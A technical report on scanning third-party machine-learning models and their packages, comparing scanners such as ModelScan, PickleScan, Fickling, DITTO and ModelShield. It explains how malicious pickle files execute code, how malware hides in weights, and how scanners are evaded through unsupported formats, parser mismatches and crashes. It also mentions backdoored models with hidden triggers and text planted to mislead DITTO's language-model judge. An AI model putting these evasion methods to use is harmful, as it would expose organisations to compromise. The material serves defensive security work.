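# Layered scanning of third-party machine-learning models and their software dependencies

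## What is layered scanning, what is it meant to stop, and who recommends it?

Layered scanning means checking a file or bundle from an outside party with several security tools before using it. The tools differ in what they inspect or how they judge it. In machine learning, the outside party is usually the publisher of a ready-made model. Training a large model costs far more than downloading one, so companies, universities and hobbyists download models from model hubs, which are websites where anyone can publish a model. The largest hub is Hugging Face. Attackers can publish on these hubs too, and a download that looks like a large table of numbers may also contain programs.

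A language model from a hub typically arrives as a folder. Most of the folder's size comes from the weights, the numbers produced by training, which can take up many gigabytes. A small configuration file describes the model's architecture, which the loading software needs to arrange those numbers. Publishers of unusual models often add helper code in Python because the standard libraries do not yet support the design. The folder may also contain a chat template, which is a small script that turns a conversation into the single stretch of text the model takes as input, and a list of packages that the user has to install first. Some formats combine several of these parts. GGUF, which people use to run language models on their own machines, stores the weights, metadata and chat template in one file. All of these are "artifacts", meaning files or bundles that an organisation takes from a third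 party to build or run a machine-learning system.

A cautious user would expect to check helper code, chat templates and packages, because they are code or bring code with them. The need to check the weights is less obvious, but a weights file can also run a program, depending on the format the publisher saved it in.

### Why opening a model can run a program

A running Python program holds a model in memory as connected objects, such as arrays of numbers, layers and settings. Saving the model converts these objects into a string of bytes. Loading the model rebuilds the objects from those bytes, a step called deserialization.

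Pickle, Python's built-in format for saved objects, stores a program that rebuilds the objects, and loading the file runs that program. One type of instruction looks up a Python function by name, and another calls that function with arguments taken from the file. A harmless model file uses these two instructions to call a function that assembles an array from raw bytes. But the format itself doesn't limit which functions a file can look up, so a malicious file can call one that starts another program during loading, before the user has given the model any input.

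A safetensors file has a much simpler layout. It opens with eight bytes giving the length of a plain-text header, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The numbers follow the header, and the loader uses the header to copy them into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the file holds only data. *PAIT TCHST 301*, an entry in the security company Palo Alto Networks' database of threats in model files, recommends the format as a way to eliminate this type of code injection. This protection covers only the weights file, not helper code or packages in the same folder.

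Pickle remains common, and much of the demand for model scanners would disappear if everyone used safetensors instead. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) describes hubs as increasingly distributing pickle-based artifacts. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) says the danger from pickle files persists because the major machine-learning frameworks use the format so widely. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy that maintains one of the scanning tools, believes that people who download a model from a public source have little or no protection against malicious files inside it.

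### Four kinds of harm

The most immediate danger is code that runs when a model is loaded. It has whatever access the user has, which on a data scientist's machine may include cloud accounts, passwords and the internal network. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces entries from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a case from February 2025 in which researchers at the security firm ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell when loaded. A reverse shell is a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the victim's computer. Hugging Face was already checking models with a scanner called Picklescan, which had not flagged these. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a joint guide from eight national cybersecurity agencies including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), adds that attackers can also place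 code outside the weights file, in a script that runs after installation or one that prepares the model's input.

Even when no publisher is malicious, a library that a model requires may contain a programming mistake, and an attacker who has read about the mistake can use it against anyone who installed that version. The eight agencies report that several major AI frameworks and libraries have had critical flaws of this kind, the worst of which let an attacker run code remotely. Public databases record known flaws and the versions they affect. Software composition analysis lists the packages a program uses and checks them against those databases, so it can find these flaws without examining the model.

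Packages can also contain malware, which a database of known flaws can help catch only after someone has reported it. On 24 March 2026 an attacker compromised LiteLLM, a Python package with more than 95 million downloads a month. According to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, two published versions stole login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, while the source code on GitHub stayed clean. Checking only the repository would therefore have missed the malware.

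Attackers can also hide malware in a model and run it later. A file of several gigabytes has plenty of room, and small changes to the weights need not visibly affect the output. According to the eight agencies, malware can hide pieces of code in a model's weights or metadata, where antivirus software may not typically look, while the model still performs as expected. MITRE CTID's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes how researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer hid ransomware inside ResNet18, an open-source image-recognition model, and had it execute automatically. Some other code has to extract the hidden malware and run it. A safetensors file can therefore store malware even though it cannot run anything, and a scanner that searches for dangerous function calls would find none in it.

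In the remaining case, someone has trained or edited the weights so that the model misbehaves, perhaps only when a hidden trigger appears in its input, even though the download contains no injected code.

### Measuring a scanner

No scanner deals with all four harms, and none is perfect on the harm it was built to catch. Three measures describe a scanner's performance. The detection rate is the share of malicious files it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files it flags. Scan coverage is the share of files it finishes analysing, which can fall short of 100% because a scanner may crash, time out or meet a format it cannot read.

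Suppose an organisation gives a scanner 1,000 files, of which 20 are malicious, with these results:

| Result | Malicious files | Harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 49 |
| Analysed and passed | 2 | 885 |
| Analysis not completed | 4 | 46 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

The scanner flagged 14 of the 20 malicious files, a detection rate of 70 per cent, and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. It finished scanning 950 of the 1,000 files, a scan coverage of 95 per cent.

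Coverage matters more here than one might expect from the 95 per cent figure. Four of the six misses are files that the scanner never finished analysing. Without them, an organisation can truthfully report that the scanner caught 14 of the 16 malicious files it analysed (87.5 per cent), rather than 14 of all 20 (70 per cent). But those four files will still get in if the organisation treats an unfinished scan with no warning as clean.

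The false-positive rate can also mislead. Even at five per cent, 49 of the 63 warnings are false alarms, because harmless files far outnumber malicious ones. The proportion of false alarms would be higher still if a smaller share of the downloads were malicious. Someone has to investigate each false alarm or decide to stop investigating warnings.

### What the eight agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, first published the joint guide on 16 October 2025. Seven more agencies signed a revised version, which NCSC-NZ released on 6 March 2026. They are from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (the National Security Agency). The changes listed in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) include new sections on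 quarantining data and testing a model's performance, and a better explanation of security tools.

The agencies begin with measures that reduce the need to scan. For models, they recommend formats that hold only weights or otherwise cannot execute code, and loading options that accept only weights. They see few significant downsides to either and want organisations to use them where possible. They also recommend reputable sources, but warn that this does not remove all risk and that organisations should treat everything from the web as untrusted. Checksums and digital signatures can show that a file has not changed since its publisher released it, but not that it was harmless to begin with. The agencies state this limit for data, and it applies to models in the same way.

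In the "Security tools" section of the chapter on models, the agencies ask organisations to consider adding tools made for machine learning, such as model scanners that look for malicious content or hidden malware, tools that imitate an attacker, and tools that evaluate performance. They write that a growing range of tools can address many of the guide's concerns, "though their effectiveness can be hard to verify", and that users should assess a tool's reputation and effectiveness for themselves before relying on it. This advice is sensible, but following it takes a lot of work. To measure a scanner's detection rate, an organisation needs a collection of known malicious models, and few organisations have one.

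The agencies give firmer advice on software, telling organisations to analyse it with malware scanning and with static and dynamic application testing. Static testing examines a program's code without running it, and dynamic testing observes the program as it runs. The agencies also ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a system's components, so that organisations can address known flaws at deployment and afterwards. Elsewhere they ask for an AIBOM, the equivalent list for a system that includes models and data.

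The agencies describe something close to an intake gate for outside data, meaning a controlled check before an artifact enters an organisation's internal systems. The organisation puts the data on dedicated, isolated machines, runs automated tests for malicious content and poisoning, and admits only data that passes a basic level of verification. The agencies include no such quarantine step in their chapter on models, but they call for a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved.

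The guide's conclusion calls for "defence in depth", the security principle of using several protections so that if one fails, others remain. The agencies mean different kinds of protection: safe formats, trusted suppliers, signatures, testing, monitoring and limited permissions. The call for defence in depth is therefore not an instruction to run several model scanners, and the guide uses the plural "model scanners" only to name a category of tool. The request for both static and dynamic testing concerns software and is in a different chapter. An organisation would be following the guide's advice on scanning closely if it used safetensors wherever it could, ran one model scanner, scanned its packages for malware and known flaws, and tested its software.

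The guide supports layered scanning that uses different tools for different parts of a download, because model scanners and package scanners check for different things. It does not directly support scanning the same model file with two or three model scanners.

### OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST

The three reference bodies that security teams consult most often on this subject take similar positions. OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, published its current list for applications built on language models, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), in August 2026. Its announcement (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026) cited contributions from hundreds of experts and research on thousands of real incidents. Supply chain risk now ranks fourth, down from third. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by the security-training company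 HackerDNA, the entry covers third-party models, the services that convert them between formats and the software that runs them. The summary also reports that OWASP explicitly says safer formats reduce the risk without eliminating it, since an attacker can also build a backdoor into the computational graph of a model in ONNX, a common exchange format.

The previous edition's entry, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, lists ten countermeasures. They include scanning components for vulnerabilities, keeping a signed SBOM, checking models by signature and file hash, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to see how it behaves. They do not include running several model scanners. The entry calls models "binary black boxes" and says static inspection can offer little assurance. That is fair for trained weights, since nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading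 them, but too pessimistic for pickle files, which contain instructions that a static scanner can read.

OWASP also publishes the AI Security Verification Standard, a catalogue of 191 testable requirements with a chapter on supply chain security for models. It is deliberately vendor-neutral and recommends no tools.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, with mitigations for them. Of the three, ATLAS comes closest to a plain instruction to scan model files. Its mitigation on vulnerability scanning, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Vulnerability Scanning*, singles out pickle and recommends that organisations scan such files for calls that could execute code, create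 new processes or open network connections. It does not specify how many scanners to use. ATLAS lists the same mitigation in its entry on unsafe AI artifacts, which also contains the Hugging Face case, where a scanner failed.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for the US government. Control RA-5 in its general catalogue covers vulnerability scanning but was not written with models in mind. In the version reproduced by Open Security Architecture, one enhancement has organisations define the breadth and depth of their scanning. This is useful for models too, because an organisation should know which parts of a download its tools examine and how closely. A second enhancement, "Automated Trend Analyses", has them compare the results of "multiple vulnerability scans" to see how results change from one scan to the next. This is not a recommendation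 to use several scanners, though the quoted phrase could be read that way out of context.

Industry guidance includes the Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which compares the strengths and limits of the leading frameworks on supply chain security. Its own recommendations are similarly broad and include continuous monitoring and robust protocols.

### Who asks for more than one scanner

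The explicit advice to layer scans comes from security companies and individual practitioners. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* states it most clearly: "A single security tool is not enough to protect against evolving threats." Sonatype advises organisations to combine static and dynamic analysis so that one can catch what the other misses. The company sells software for securing supply chains, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. The advice may still be sound, but measurements are needed to test it.

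McRee, writing for the Internet Storm Center of the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, recommends starting with the scanner ModelScan and also looking closely at Fickling, the tool from Trail of Bits. He mainly calls for scanning a pre-trained model before anyone loads it, again after training, and again before deployment. Repeated scanning guards against tampering between those points, but repeating it with the same tool would do little about a malicious file that the tool cannot recognise. Nice (2026), also at SANS, compared four static tools in *Detecting AI Pickling* and called reliance on a single one for pass/fail decisions "brittle".

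Other vendors do not ask for a second scanner. Palo Alto Networks advises users to vet third-party models, including by scanning them, and to load untrusted ones in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. A sandbox contains the damage from a malicious file that the first scanner missed, while a second scanner helps only if it catches that file.

How much a second scanner adds depends on which files the first one missed. Suppose the scanner in the example, which detected 14 of 20 files, is paired with another that also detects 14, and the organisation holds back every file that at least one of them flags (an any-flag rule). If both scanners miss the same six files, the combined detection rate is still 70 per cent, and the second scanner has added only its running costs and perhaps more false alarms. If the second scanner catches all six, the combined rate is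 100 per cent. Each scanner's own detection rate is the same in both cases, so an organisation cannot tell from those rates which case it is in. The argument for running several scanners on one file therefore depends on different scanners catching what the others miss.

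## How does a scanner judge a model file?

How two scanners classify files largely determines whether they tend to miss the same ones. Most scanners concentrate on pickle files, so a very small one is enough to show how their methods differ.

### The pickle virtual machine

The instructions in a pickle file run on the pickle virtual machine, a simple machine that Python simulates in software. It works mainly on a stack, a pile of objects that instructions add to and take from at the top. A separate area, the memo, stores objects for reuse. According to Python's notes on the format, the machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It runs each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one called STOP. The object left on the stack is the result of loading the file.

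Ohayon and colleagues count 68 instructions, most of which handle plain data. Python's manual lists the six instructions in a file that holds the pair (1, 2). One gives the format version, two push the numbers, one joins them into a pair, one copies the pair to the memo, and the last is STOP. Such a file cannot start a program, because none of its instructions reaches outside the virtual machine that runs them.

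Arrays, layers and other objects from machine-learning libraries have no instruction of their own, so rebuilding them also requires instructions that look up a function or class and call it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) names these import and invoke. An import instruction puts the function or class it looks up on the stack. An invoke instruction takes a function and its arguments off the stack and puts the result in their place. A third kind, alter, changes an existing object, for example by adding an entry to a dictionary.

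The file below uses all three. It stores an ordered dictionary, a set of named values in a fixed order, with one entry recording that a model has two layers. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, usually stores a model's weights in this type of dictionary.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 2 | Notes the version of the format | Empty |
| GLOBAL collections OrderedDict | Imports the class OrderedDict from Python's collections library | The class |
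| EMPTY_TUPLE | Pushes an empty set of arguments | The class, no arguments |
| REDUCE | Calls the class with those arguments | An empty dictionary |
| BINUNICODE "layers" | Pushes a piece of text | The dictionary, "layers" |
| BININT1 2 | Pushes a number | The dictionary, "layers", 2 |
| SETITEM | Stores the number in the dictionary under that name | The dictionary with its entry |
| STOP | Hands the dictionary to the user's program | Empty |

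A malicious pickle file can contain the same instructions as a harmless one and differ only in the function and arguments it names. Because the pickle machine never skips or repeats an instruction, a scanner can list every import and call in a file without running any of them. It is harder to determine what a function does when called, because its code is in Python or a library, not in the file. In version 2.3, Python's developers stopped suggesting that untrusted pickles might be safe to load, noting that nobody had done the security analysis needed to guarantee it.

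Newer versions of the pickle format, including version 5, which current Python uses by default, have an import instruction that takes the library and function names from the stack instead of containing them. Earlier instructions in the file push those names onto the stack as text, so a scanner has to track the stack to know what the file imports. The scanner also has to find the pickle before it can examine it, because PyTorch now puts its pickle in a ZIP archive with the arrays, and other libraries compress theirs. Its verdict covers only the pickles it has found.

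### Comparing a file with known malware

ClamAV, a free antivirus program that was not designed for pickles, searches a file's bytes for signatures, which are patterns taken from malware that analysts have already studied. VirusTotal is an online service that collects verdicts from dozens of antivirus engines. Ohayon and colleagues computed a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint of its contents, and checked on VirusTotal whether any engine had ever flagged a file with the same hash. This avoids uploading a large or confidential model, but changing a single byte gives the file a new hash.

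ClamAV would find no signature in the dictionary file and would report it as clean. VirusTotal would probably have no record of it, which an organisation should not read as a clean result. Both methods are more likely to miss malware than to flag harmless files, because they depend on someone having recorded the same malware before. In the main dataset that Ohayon and colleagues used, ClamAV flagged 3.8 per cent of the malicious files and VirusTotal 7.7 per cent. Each passed more than 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

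### Judging imports by name

ModelScan, an open-source tool from the security company Protect AI, checks the functions that a pickle imports against a denylist of operations known to be dangerous. It similarly checks Keras and TensorFlow files for unsafe operators. The only import in the dictionary file is OrderedDict, which is harmless and not on the list, so ModelScan reports "No issues found". To show what a warning looks like, McRee (2025), in *ModelScan*, took a harmless model that classifies the sentiment of text and added a command that read his Google Cloud credentials. ModelScan identified the function that ran the command and rated the finding as critical.

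A denylist passes any dangerous function that isn't on it. Trail of Bits argues that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. Denylists can also cause false alarms, because some functions have both harmful and harmless uses. One is `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name. Many object-detection models call it while loading. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested several scanners on the files published with PickleBall, a research tool that restricts what a model can import. ModelScan raised 16 false alarms on 252 harmless files, all because its denylist includes `getattr`. Removing the function from the list would prevent those alarms, but attackers could then use it freely.

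PickleScan, one of the scanners that Hugging Face runs, checks imports against a denylist and an allowlist. It grades an import as dangerous if it is on the denylist, safe if it is on the allowlist and suspicious if it is on neither. OrderedDict is on the allowlist, so PickleScan's summary shows zero infected files.

The kind of mistake PickleScan tends to make depends on how an organisation handles suspicious imports. If the organisation allows them, PickleScan works like a denylist and misses dangerous imports that nobody has listed. If it blocks them, PickleScan works like an allowlist and stops harmless models that use an unfamiliar library. The tool's report is little help in deciding whether to allow an import, because it gives the import's name but not how the file uses it. Qin and colleagues make the same criticism of ModelScan.

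Fickling, from Trail of Bits, gives more detail by decompiling the pickle, or translating it back into readable Python code. Its own version of the pickle machine works out what each instruction would do without executing it. The dictionary file becomes a few lines of code that import OrderedDict, create an empty dictionary and add the entry for "layers".

Fickling then checks this code by comparing its imports with an allowlist, looking for calls to functions such as `eval`, which runs text as code, and noting any variable that the code assigns but never uses. Loading a model normally means calling functions for their results, so an unused variable may mean that a function was called only for its side effect. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) treats unused variables as much weaker evidence than an unsafe import. Fickling's report gives a severity,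 an explanation and the line of code responsible. The tool's documentation, Trail of Bits' *Fickling*, includes an example in which a call to `eval` with an unused result is rated "OVERTLY_MALICIOUS".

An allowlist tends to raise false alarms because it flags anything not on the list, harmful or not, and the number of false alarms depends on what the list includes. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling's default list accepts only a few of Python's built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`, and that the tool flagged nearly every harmless model they tried. With a list that short, even the dictionary file could produce a warning.

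Trail of Bits has also compiled a longer list for machine learning, using 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories. The list includes an import only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of an object, fetch other Python objects or start another round of deserialization. In the company's own benchmark, this list stopped every malicious file and accepted 99 per cent of the safe ones. The safe files came from public Hugging Face repositories, so the 99 per cent may not hold for models built with rarer libraries. The malicious files were copies of the safe ones with payloads added. Users turn this list on inside their own program, where Fickling blocks unlisted imports as a model loads, so in this mode it is a restricted loader as well as a scanner.

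### Separate checks for each format

The rules for pickle imports do not apply to an ONNX graph or a GGUF file. ModelAudit, another open-source tool, has 44 separate scanners and selects the ones that suit the file. It examines the instructions in a pickle, checks Keras models for Lambda layers, which can contain arbitrary Python code, and checks archives for entries that would unpack outside the intended folder. It also searches for passwords, access keys, web addresses and unusual patterns in the weights. Each finding includes a severity, an explanation and, for pickles, a position in the file.

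ModelAudit should find no problems in the dictionary file and finish with exit code 0. Automated systems can read the scan's result from this code, which is 0 if the scan found no problems, 1 if it found security issues, and 2 if the scan itself ran into errors. ModelAudit also reports when it has read only part of a file, and it rejects RAR archives as unsupported instead of skipping them.

Running so many checks makes false alarms more likely. On the PickleBall files, Ali and Case found that ModelAudit missed only two of 84 malicious files but flagged 91 of 252 harmless ones. Some of these false alarms came from ordinary dictionaries of weights, which ModelAudit flagged as attempts to exploit a known vulnerability. Others came from the names of a model's parameters, which it flagged as dangerous built-in functions.

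### Counting instructions

SafePickle, the scanner that Ohayon and colleagues developed, has no list of imports. It counts how often each type of instruction occurs in a pickle and divides by the total:

f(i) = number of instructions of type i ÷ number of all instructions

The dictionary file has eight instructions, all of different types, so each of those types scores 1/8 and every other type scores zero. Dividing by the total number of instructions lets SafePickle compare small files with large ones. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, then uses these scores to predict whether the file is malicious. The prediction does not identify a particular import or instruction, so a human reviewer has little to check.

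The calculation does not use the names of imported functions, so two files that differ only in which function they import give the classifier identical numbers. The method can work only if malicious pickles tend to have a different mix of instructions than benign ones. This seems plausible for a file that contains little except a payload, but less so for a large model with one added call, which would barely change the proportions.

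Ohayon and colleagues collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, then trained classifiers on some and tested them on others. Their best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It detected 87.5 per cent of the malicious test files and passed 96.9 per cent of the harmless ones. They report an F1 score of 90.0, compared with 62.8 for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of warnings that are correct.

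This comparison exaggerates SafePickle's lead. The published percentages fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which the random forest correctly detected 14 malicious files and raised four false alarms. Those counts give an F1 score of 82.4 for detecting malicious files. Averaging this with the score for recognising harmless files gives the reported 90.0, but the published scores for PickleScan and ClamAV match the detection of malicious files alone. The result for ModelScan, another rival, is also doubtful, because Ohayon and colleagues report that it flagged every harmless file in the PickleBall dataset, whereas Ali and Case, as noted above, counted 16 false alarms.

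SafePickle did worse on files from outside the team's own dataset. When the random forest was trained on the team's files and tested on PickleBall's, it detected 93.0 per cent of the malicious files but wrongly flagged 39.2 per cent of the harmless ones, up from about 3 per cent on the team's own files. (The paper gives an F1 score of 81.2 for this test, but these rates imply a score below 60.) The classifier still flagged all nine evasive files that the team had recreated from earlier research, as well as five real malicious files.

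A classifier typically errs by flagging harmless files that differ from its training data. DynaHug, which applies machine learning to a model's behaviour while it loads, is an extreme case. When Ali and Case ran a version trained on text-generation models, it flagged all 336 PickleBall files.

### Following an import to its use

Whether a use of `getattr` is harmless or malicious depends on what the file does with it. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, reconstructs this context without running the dangerous parts of the file.

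DITTO first lets the real framework, such as PyTorch, open the file, so it examines the same pickles the framework would load. It takes over just before loading starts and runs the routine instructions in an emulated pickle machine. If an import isn't on PyTorch's list of safe imports, DITTO puts a placeholder on the stack instead. Any later call or alteration that involves the placeholder produces another placeholder, with a record of its origin. DITTO also tracks changes to a registry in which Python stores imports by number, because a file can use the registry to fetch a function without naming it.

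A large model can produce thousands of these records, most of them irrelevant to security. DITTO starts from the suspicious operations, works back through everything they depend on and discards the rest. On average, this reduced the records from about 255,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to about 28,000. For one malicious model, only two of 258 recorded steps remained, in which the file imported `eval` and used it to run the attacker's code.

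A language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the remaining steps and returns a verdict of "likely benign" or "likely malicious" with its reasons. It has nothing to assess in the dictionary file, because OrderedDict is on PyTorch's list. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged YOLO11, an object-detection model, for using `getattr`. DITTO found that the file used `getattr` to fetch an ordinary method of the model's detection layer, and correctly passed the file.

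If the context is incomplete, the default language model tends to judge a file malicious, so DITTO's remaining errors are mostly false alarms. The model also sometimes describes normal loading but still returns a malicious verdict. A different language model can change the balance of errors. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of 92 malicious files, which were demonstrations of an attack that did no real damage.

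An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. When Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, DITTO still flagged the file, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. Because of its extra analysis, DITTO averaged 4.2 seconds per scan, compared with about 0.2 seconds for each of the three scanners that judge imports by name.

### Running the model

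All the scanners described in detail so far are static: they inspect a file without running any code hidden in it. A dynamic scanner loads the model in an isolated environment and records what happens. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, built one that later papers call ModelTracer. It loads a model in a Docker container, which separates the model from the rest of the computer. It keeps one log of calls to Python functions and another of system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, use the network or start another program.

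ModelTracer searches both records for a few warning signs, including opening a network socket, starting a program, changing a file's permissions and running text as code. Loading the dictionary file should produce none of these. The recording covers only the loading stage, so ModelTracer would miss a payload that runs only when someone uses the model.

Casey and colleagues used ModelTracer to analyse 12,973 models and flagged 86, of which 14 proved to be malicious. The other 72 had opened a socket that connected only to the same computer and closed it immediately. The team also examined a random sample of 383 models by hand and found no missed malware, but malicious models were so rare that the sample was too small to show much. If ModelTracer had missed another 14 malicious models, there would still have been about a two in three chance that a random sample of 383 contained none of them.

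The socket rule also caused a false alarm described in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026). One model in the PickleBall dataset is labeled "malicious" but contains no payload. Two scanners with very different methods both wrongly flagged it, ModelTracer because it opened a socket during loading and Fickling because it imported a package from outside Python's standard library.

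Ali and Case designed a newer dynamic scanner, ModelShield, to reduce such false alarms. It connects each system call to the model operation that caused it, which separates the model's behaviour from the framework's activity. It then looks for harmful sequences of calls. For example, it gives a warning if a model reads a private key and then sends a similar amount of data over the network, but not if the model only opens the key. ModelShield also runs the model on artificial input to catch payloads that start only when the model is in use.

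ModelShield raised no false alarms on PickleBall's 252 harmless files, but it detected only 47 of the 84 labelled malicious. Ali and Case traced the 37 misses to these causes:

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| The code ran but did nothing that ModelShield counts as harmful | 23 |
| The code needed a missing package | 5 |
| The code worked only on Windows | 4 |
| The code failed before doing anything | 4 |
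| The file was harmless and had the wrong label | 1 |

Of the 23 files in the first row, 16 only printed a message. An organisation may still want to reject such a file, because the message proves that someone has put code into the model. A static scanner can find that code whether or not it does damage. A dynamic scanner can report only what the code did on one machine during one run, so it may miss code that waits for a particular date or input. After Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected five of the files it had previously missed.

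Dynamic scanners have an advantage when an attacker disguises the code. An unfamiliar function name or an unusual form of compression can get a file past a static scanner, but the code must still carry out the attack when it runs. ModelShield detected all 29 published disguises that Ali and Case tried, although they had given most of the test files a payload with easily visible behaviour.

Running a model also takes longer than reading it. ModelShield's median time was 12.3 seconds per model, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for PickleScan and Fickling and about 2.4 seconds for ModelScan and ModelAudit. Running a model can also execute malicious code, so Qin and colleagues considered ModelTracer unsafe to use on a local machine and left it out of their comparison.

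Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner, and their results on the PickleBall files support this. PickleScan missed only five of the 84 files labelled malicious, so it must have flagged at least 32 of the 37 that ModelShield missed.

### The scanners side by side

In 2026, Ali and Case tested the versions of ModelScan, PickleScan and ModelAudit listed in the table below. Ohayon and colleagues used the listed version of ClamAV, 1.5.1. Trail of Bits released Fickling 0.1.13 in November 2026. Its documentation lists eight types of PyTorch file, which require an optional component, but Ali and Case found that version 0.1.11 could not read PyTorch archives. The last four tools in the table come from research papers.

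| Tool | Formats | Method | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV 1.5.1 | Any file | Searches for signatures of known malware | Passes malware that nobody has recorded |
| VirusTotal | Any file | Looks up earlier verdicts by hash | Passes new or slightly altered files |
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | Pickle, PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow | Denylist of imports and operators | Passes dangerous functions that are not on the list |
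| PickleScan 1.0.4 | Pickle and formats that contain it | Denylist and allowlist of imports | Depends on how the user treats suspicious imports |
| Fickling 0.1.13 | Pickle, PyTorch | Decompilation and an allowlist | Flags harmless models with unfamiliar imports |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | Most model formats, archives and configuration files | Separate checks for each format | Flags harmless files that resemble a known problem |
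| SafePickle | Pickle and formats that contain it | Classifier trained on instruction frequencies | Flags harmless files unlike its training data |
| DITTO | Pickle and formats that contain it | Emulation, then analysis by a language model | Flags harmless files when the context is incomplete |
| ModelTracer | Formats that it can load | Records function and system calls during loading | Flags harmless network activity; misses code that runs later |
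| ModelShield | 36 formats | Matches system calls to harmful sequences during loading and use | Passes code that does nothing harmful during the run |

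## Why does every scanner miss some dangerous files?

To judge a model file correctly, a scanner has to recognise the format, find the parts that the framework will load and read them to the end. It then has to spot the dangerous operation and work out what it will do. A dangerous file can get through if any of these steps fails, and each failure needs a different fix. For example, a longer denylist doesn't help if the scanner cannot open the file. Security researchers have evaded scanners at each of these steps, and maintainers have since fixed many of the reported flaws.

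### The scanner does not support the format

Frameworks can open more file formats than most scanners can, partly because they keep supporting old formats and accept compressed ones. Ali and Case found that ModelScan and PickleScan could not read several older or compressed formats that frameworks still load normally. Scanners need constant maintenance because a change to a framework may require a matching change to the scanner.

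On 27 March 2026 an attacker uploaded a model to Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell when loaded. The file used an older PyTorch format, and for three days none of the site's scanners flagged it. The model had 108 downloads by the time Ali and Case detected it with ModelShield. They also tried ModelAudit, which can read that format, and it flagged the file. Simply checking the file's size would have raised suspicion too, because the attacker presented it as a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but it was only 10 kilobytes long.

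An organisation can close this gap by admitting only formats that at least one of its scanners supports. It should confirm support with a test file in each format, since a tool may list a format as supported but fail on some versions of it. ModelScan's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, documents an option that prints the files the tool skipped.

### The scanner and the framework read different parts of the file

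PickleScan and PyTorch each have their own code for opening an archive and finding the pickles inside. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) argues that PickleScan has to interpret a file exactly as PyTorch would, because any difference gives an attacker somewhere to hide malicious code. JFrog, a software company that sells its own model scanning, found that PickleScan used a file's extension to determine how to read it, while PyTorch used the contents.

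Sonatype had earlier found that PickleScan also relied on file extensions inside archives, so it could skip a pickle that PyTorch would load. PickleScan's maintainer fixed that flaw by version 0.0.23 and the one JFrog reported in 0.0.31. The same weakness can affect the label a hub shows its users. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a test in which PickleScan recognised a malicious pickle under some extensions and labelled it "not a pickle" under others.

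Developers can avoid many of these errors by identifying files from their contents and examining everything in an archive. DITTO, which leaves this step to the framework, analysed seven test files that ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all failed to scan. However, DITTO's analysis depends on identifying the loading function the user will call. By default, it selects one based on the file's extension. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can be wrong, so users can specify the function themselves.

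### The scanner crashes or runs out of time

A framework may load a damaged file that a stricter scanner cannot open. JFrog found that PickleScan stopped with an error on archives containing a fault that PyTorch ignores. OSV's *PYSEC 2025 152* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that the scanner halts before it reaches the malicious pickle, and someone then loads the file believing it is safe.

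Scanners can also take too long. ModelAudit hung indefinitely on three of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face. In their large survey, ModelShield stopped after 300 seconds and accepted files only up to 5 gigabytes, which would exclude some larger language models.

Cisco, a networking and security company, developed a tool called pickle-fuzzer to find crashes before attackers do. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Random changes work well for simple formats, but they usually break a pickle so badly that a scanner rejects it at once, leaving most of the scanner's code untested. Cisco's tool therefore builds unusual files that still obey the rules of the format. It keeps its own simulated stack and memo and repeats these steps:

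1. List the instructions that would be valid at this point in the file.
2. Pick one at random and sometimes alter its arguments.
3. Write the instruction to the file.
4. Update the stack and memo to reflect what the instruction does.

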